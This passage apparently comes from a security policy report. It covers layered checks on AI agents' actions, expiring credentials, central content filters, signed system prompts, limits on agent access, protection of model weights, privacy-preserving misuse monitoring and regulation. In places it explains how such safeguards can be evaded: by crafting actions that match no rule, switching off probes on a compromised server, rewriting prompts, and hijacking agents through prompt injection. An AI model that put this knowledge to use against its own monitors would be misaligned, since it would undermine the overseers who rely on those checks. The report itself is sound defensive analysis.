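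*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks that decide whether an agent may take an action miss the same actions. The checks were a set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the text of the action, and four language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with about 1.1% if their errors had been independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of those judges, almost exactly what independence predicts.

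A company that wants a second check on an agent's actions should therefore probably choose a different kind of check rather than another language model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, so this advice may matter more over time. But Yang's test didn't include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The test also didn't consider where the checks run, and even different kinds of checks are exposed to the same flaws if they run on the same server.

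### Replacing keys that never expire

The stolen keys in the Storm-2139 case worked until Microsoft cancelled them, because an ordinary API key has no expiry date. Owners are often slow to remove or cancel leaked credentials. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found that working credentials exposed on websites stayed public for 12 months on average, and that the number still exposed fell by only 10% in the first month. OpenAI keys were exposed for less time, partly because OpenAI's API is newer. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of the leaked credentials the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

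The remedy is called workload identity federation. A program gets a signed token from a system its company already uses to identify programs, such as Google's cloud. The AI provider checks the signature against rules the company set, then issues its own short-lived token. Anthropic made this generally available in June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar system. Anthropic's tokens last an hour by default, and customers can choose anything from a minute to a day.

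An accidentally published token will usually have expired before a thief finds it. Expiry helps less against the operator hrbrmstr observed, who tried stolen credentials within ten seconds. Neither company's documentation includes a figure for how much theft the change prevents.

Old keys keep working alongside the new tokens so that companies can move one program at a time. If both are present, Anthropic's software tools use the old key. A company that forgets to remove the old key may believe it has finished the move while its programs still use a key that never expires.

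According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the method is only as strong as the system that issues the original identity. Someone running code on the study helper's server could request new tokens just as the study helper does. Expiry also doesn't limit what a token permits, and by default Anthropic's tokens grant the same access as an API key for the same workspace. OpenAI lets customers narrow a token's permissions and recommends a separate identity for each program, which would stop a thief from using the study helper's token for the company's other projects.

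### Filters that no caller can skip

If the study helper's own code calls the content filter, a developer can forget to include it in a new feature, and an intruder on the web server can remove it. Neither can happen if the provider runs the filter as part of every call to the model.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced central control of this kind for Bedrock in April 2026. According to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), a security team can choose a filter in the company's main account, and Bedrock applies it to every model call from the company's other accounts. The filter should cover even a model service that an LLMjacker switches on in an unmonitored account. It doesn't cover models outside Bedrock, and an intruder in the main account might be able to loosen it for the whole company.

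A filter that checks every call has to add little to computing costs and rarely be wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added computing cost of the new version at about 1%. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* gives the new version's false-positive rate as 0.05%. On a million harmless requests a day, this would reduce mistaken refusals from roughly 3,800 to 500.

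Most of the compute savings come from running the larger classifier less often. A small probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to that classifier. Customers can't route requests around the probe because it reads this activity as the model runs. But an intruder who takes over the model server could switch off the probe, which runs there too, so a provider worried about a breach of its own servers needs at least one check on a separate machine.

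### Prompts that an intruder can't quietly rewrite

Lilli kept its system prompts in the same database as its users' searches, so a flaw in the search function could threaten both. The simplest fix is to let the application read prompts but not change them. Staff would edit prompts through a separate program with its own login. An SQL injection flaw in the search function might still expose the prompts, but the database would reject an attempt to rewrite them.

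A digital signature can help protect a prompt if an intruder gets write access to it. Once a colleague has approved the prompt, a separate system signs the exact text with a secret key. The application checks the signature before using the prompt and rejects the text if even one word has changed. The company has to keep the signing key off the application server, or an intruder there could sign their own prompt. The signature should also cover a version number that the application checks, so that an intruder can't bring back an older, weaker prompt whose signature is still valid.

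Filter thresholds, an agent's approval settings, and the history of changes to them need the same protection. If the application can write to that history, an intruder may be able to erase the evidence. Anthropic applies this principle to its own staff. When a reviewer opens a customer's stored conversation, the system records it in a log that reviewers can't change or suppress, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

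These controls slow down fixes to badly worded prompts, which is a real drawback for a team that edits prompts every day. They also prove only who approved the text. The xAI employee who changed Grok's prompt could have signed the edit if one person's approval was enough, so important prompts need a second approver. An intruder who controls the application server can remove the signature check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends putting nothing critical in a system prompt because outsiders may be able to read it. It also makes sense to keep important rules, such as which student's records the study helper may open, out of the prompt and have separate software enforce them.

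No published study seems to have measured how often signed prompts stop an attack.

### Failing closed for the gravest harms

Azure lets every request through when its content filter is unavailable. A provider could instead block only requests about the most serious subjects during an outage. It would then need a way to recognize those subjects without the filter.

Anthropic's two-part design could still offer some protection if its larger classifier stopped working. The provider could block every exchange the probe flagged and allow the rest. At the published flagging rate, this would block about one exchange in 18 during the outage, instead of all of them. If the probe failed too, the provider would have to either block every exchange or accept the risk of allowing them unchecked.

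A grace period can also make failing closed less disruptive. Anthropic's software tools try to renew a token two minutes before it expires. If they can't reach the service, they keep using the current token, which is still valid, and report an error only if renewal also fails in the last 30 seconds. This lets the program get through a short outage without sending a request with expired credentials.

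### Limiting what an agent can do

Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs. If the study helper needs to look up one student's timetable, its login shouldn't be able to open other students' records or change grades. An attacker who hijacks the model with a prompt injection then can't do those things either, unless the records system has a flaw of its own.

An agent can use keys without seeing them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) evaluates a design that keeps keys in a separate vault, out of the text the model reads. A model can't reveal a key it has never read, although a hijacked agent might still get the vault to use the key for it. The paper also cites a June 2024 incident in which Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted apps. Platforms that run agents hold many customers'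 credentials in one place, so they need to limit what each credential can do and be able to replace all of them quickly.

Some dangerous actions, such as deleting files, are part of an agent's job. Taking away the permission would make the agent useless, so these actions need a check each time. Yang tried adding either the fixed rules or a fourth model to every group of three model judges. Across the four groups, the rules made 86 extra catches and the fourth model made 22. The difference was smaller, 31 to 21, when Yang counted a request for human review as a catch.

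A check's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it would add to the other checks. An extra pack of rules cut by 20% the share of dangerous actions that the rules missed, but it caught nothing that the groups of judges had let through. The rules also depended heavily on familiar cases, and they missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set of cloud and networking tasks they weren't written for.

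### Making stolen weights harder to use

Encrypting a model's weights protects a stolen copy only if the thief doesn't also get the key. Hardware attestation can help keep the key separate from the weights. A chip in the server measures the software that has loaded and signs the result. A key service on another machine compares this measurement with that of the approved version and releases the key only if they match. If an intruder restarts the server with a program that leaves out the content filter, the measurement changes and the key service doesn't release the key.

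The approved program can still have flaws. Attestation would have confirmed that a server was running the official version of Ollama, but that version had the memory leak Cyera found. An intruder who exploits such a flaw is working inside software that has already passed attestation.

A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. If those servers could send out only one gigabyte an hour, copying a 500-gigabyte model would take about three weeks, which gives the developer time to notice. Text replies are small, so a limit doesn't have to slow the service much. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025. They protect small models less, since a 7-gigabyte model could be copied in seven hours at the same rate. They also don't stop an intruder from using the model on the developer's servers without copying it.

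### Monitoring without keeping customers' data

Microsoft lets some customers with confidential data turn off abuse monitoring, so a thief who steals one of their keys may go unnoticed. Anthropic faced a similar conflict between privacy and monitoring with its most capable models. On June 9, 2026, it began keeping those models' prompts and replies for 30 days, even for business customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store conversations. Anthropic explained that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, someone may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works, which is cheap to do with a stolen key.

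Many regulated businesses found the models difficult to use on these terms. On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a customer can store its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems analyse recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and alert the customer if they find a pattern. No Anthropic employee needs to read the conversations.

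*Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that a public beta opened on November 23. Each alert, called a Safety Case, contains no prompts or replies, so a company can send it to its usual security software without spreading confidential text. The company's security team then reviews the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic. Amazon runs the monitoring on Bedrock, and Google runs it on its own cloud. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) noted that support for Microsoft's Foundry platform was still to come.

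OpenAI was testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, by August. It sends OpenAI the safety signal but not the prompts or replies behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer. The customer also needs staff to handle the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Sending alerts to the customer makes sense if a thief has stolen the customer's key, but much less sense if the customer's own management approved the misuse.

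The design also depends on the security of the customer's cloud account. In Google's LLMjacking cases, attackers often controlled much more of the victim's account than a single model key. Such an intruder might be able to delete the stored conversations or close the alerts before anyone read them. Keeping the storage in a separate account with its own administrators would reduce this risk. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether the model stops answering if the storage becomes unavailable, and it gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

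### What governments and developers require

UK and US guidance mostly treats attacks on AI as a branch of cybersecurity. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA published with other countries' agencies in 2023, covers security from a system's design to its daily operation. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) deals more directly with the problem at Lilli, because it asks developers to log changes to system prompts. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a voluntary NIST draft from January 2025, comes closer to a joint assessment of security and misuse, because it treats theft of the model as one of the routes to misuse.

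The EU's binding AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. High-risk systems, which include some used in education and hiring, must be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. This requirement seems to cover an intruder rewriting a system prompt, whether through SQL injection or with a stolen password.

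The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It asks for a single framework covering safety and security but has separate commitments for each, with jailbreak resistance under safety and protection against weight theft under security. California's SB 53 (2025) similarly requires large developers to publish how they reduce catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased weights.

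In 2025, the leading developers' frameworks also separated deployment safeguards from security. Anthropic had a standard for each, OpenAI distinguished safeguards against misuse from security controls, and Google DeepMind distinguished deployment mitigations from security mitigations. Sufficiently capable models needed both kinds of protection.

None of these documents clearly requires a developer to test whether its filters, prompts and monitoring still work after an ordinary break-in.
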